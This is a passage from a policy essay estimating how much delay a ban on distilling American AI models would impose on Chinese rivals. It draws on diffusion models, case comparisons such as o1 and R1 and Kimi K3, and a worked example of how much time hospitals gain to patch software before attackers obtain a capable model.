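$F$ is the leader's capability and $F_B$ is the follower's. The first term is the follower's own research, which speeds up as its computing power grows and its models improve. The second is diffusion, which closes a fraction $\delta$ of the gap each month. With the values Gan assumes, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped advancing.

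Solving the equation without diffusion gives about 20 months. Removing diffusion, the source of 81% of the follower's initial progress, therefore adds only eight months, partly because the follower's own research keeps accelerating. Diffusion here includes published ideas and other ways knowledge spreads. If distillation accounted for half of diffusion, stopping distillation would add about three months. Gan took the main targets from a scenario about more advanced AI, so these results illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate China's position.

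Another rough calculation starts from efficiency. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If distillation makes training $m$ times more efficient and general progress reduces the computing required by a factor of $r$ a year, a laboratory without a teacher would need

$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln r}\ \text{years}$$

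for general progress to make up the difference. With $m = 3$, which is in line with Epoch AI's tentative estimate, the wait is 12 months if $r$ is 3, and about three if $r$ is 60. The estimate by Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra that distillation had shortened the American lead by six to nine months falls within this range, but the range is too wide to confirm it. It also assumes that the rival can't evade the ban, use an open-weight teacher or buy more computing power.

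### What natural experiments show

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 with its reasoning traces hidden, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Hiding the traces delayed DeepSeek by at most those four months, and probably by less, since training on visible traces would also have taken time.

Customers could still collect o1's answers, so this was a test of hiding traces rather than banning distillation. Knowing that the approach worked may have helped other laboratories as much as any output. Epoch AI notes that several laboratories followed o1 within months, and estimates that R1 used about a tenth as much training computation as o1, although its figure for o1 is a guess. Earlier, academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release despite limited public information.

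The countermeasures of 2026 haven't clearly changed the lag. Moonshot released Kimi K3 five months after Anthropic's February disclosures and claimed that it performed "competitively" with Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). UK AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. By contrast, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the overall lag of open-weight models had grown slightly from the three-month average in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis.

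These figures are too early to show the effect of the strongest measures. Laboratories probably trained many of the models on data collected before February, and Anthropic began enforcing its conversation check at the end of August, only on new accounts. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 was delayed after that, but this is one case with several possible causes.

Uneven skills are poor evidence of where a model's abilities came from, though some observers treat them as a sign of distillation. Kimi K3 did much worse in cyber operations and mathematics than its popular benchmark scores suggested, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* says that both gaps could suggest distillation. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20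 on average. Distilling from a model that refuses cyber requests would leave such a gap. But GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag in cyber skills than overall, and Anthropic has accused its developer of distillation too.

A better test would compare how far a rival trails in skills that a provider protects and in skills it doesn't. Suppose the rival trails by five months in two skills before the provider starts refusing requests for one of them. A year later, the rival trails by eight months in the protected skill and six in the other. The two-month difference is a rough estimate of the refusals' effect, provided the rival didn't also move its researchers to the unprotected skill.

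### What the extra months are worth

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why a delay has some value even if every rival eventually catches up. When training gets cheaper, more developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), and those who could already afford it can get a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The largest investor therefore tends to discover a dangerous capability first, and by the time smaller investors reach it, the leader has a stronger model that it might use for defence.

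Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available. She thinks society needs this time to build resilience against misuse, according to a summary in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop capabilities from spreading. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

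A distillation ban can lengthen an adaptation buffer, but how much that helps depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and attackers would have a copy after 4 months if distillation were unrestricted. The table shows the share of vulnerable systems that hospitals would have repaired before attackers got a copy, both without a ban and with the 1-month and 3-month delays from the example above.

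| Speed of repair | No delay | 1-month delay | 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining systems every 2 months | 75% | 82% | 91% |
| Half of the remaining systems every 12 months | 21% | 25% | 33% |
| No repairs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With slow repairs, two-thirds of the systems are still vulnerable after the longer delay. Faster repairs would protect more hospitals than the restriction does, since moving from the slow rate to the fast one raises the share of systems repaired after four months from 21% to 75%. The restriction could also reduce the benefit of the delay if its access rules kept the people making the repairs from using the model, which is the risk Commey describes.

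The buffer ends at different times for different users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that websites can remove a published model, which significantly hinders many casual malicious users. Skilled attackers may already have a copy, so defenders should plan around the date of the first capable open release.

A delay has a different value when the aim is to protect revenue. The provider gains months with less competition at its customers' expense. Sen and colleagues find that penalties strong enough to stop distillation can let the provider charge monopoly prices. They also find that distillation can leave users better off by giving them a good, cheaper model. A government that counts only the provider's gain would overestimate the benefit to the country.

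### Whether a ban strengthens the rival

A ban could also shorten future delays by pushing rivals to build for themselves what they now take from American models. The commentator for Interconnected expects them to build a data industry, for example. Similarly, Epoch AI says that a shortage of computing power pushes laboratories to try risky methods that save a lot of it. It adds that distillation mainly helps a rival catch up, while inventing better methods could let it overtake the leaders.

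In the earlier example, the ban caused a 3-month delay once evasion had become slow. Suppose the rival responds by building a data industry, which cuts its teacher-free time for the next capability from 9 months to 6. The delay then falls to 2 months. If later improvements cut the teacher-free time to 4 months, the ban has no effect, and the rival no longer depends on American models.

This objection is weaker the more likely it is that the rival would have built the industry anyway. Chinese laboratories already run large-scale reinforcement learning and have commercial reasons to want better data. A laboratory with both its own data and a teacher would presumably progress faster than one with only its own data. Replacing a teacher also takes money away from other research, and Sen and colleagues assume that a competitor that can't distil pays more for its data or gets worse data.

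Raising prices to discourage distillation can backfire. In one version of Sen and colleagues' model, when the provider's price starts low, raising it makes the competitor distil more, because a higher price lets the competitor profit more from a good imitation. Further increases reduce distillation only once the price is above a certain level.

The risk of strengthening a rival is greatest when a ban is permanent and covers ordinary skills, because the rival then has the most time and the largest market to recover the cost of building a substitute. A restriction that covers a new model's most dangerous skills for its first six months gives the rival less reason to build an industry, and it applies when defenders have had the least time to prepare.
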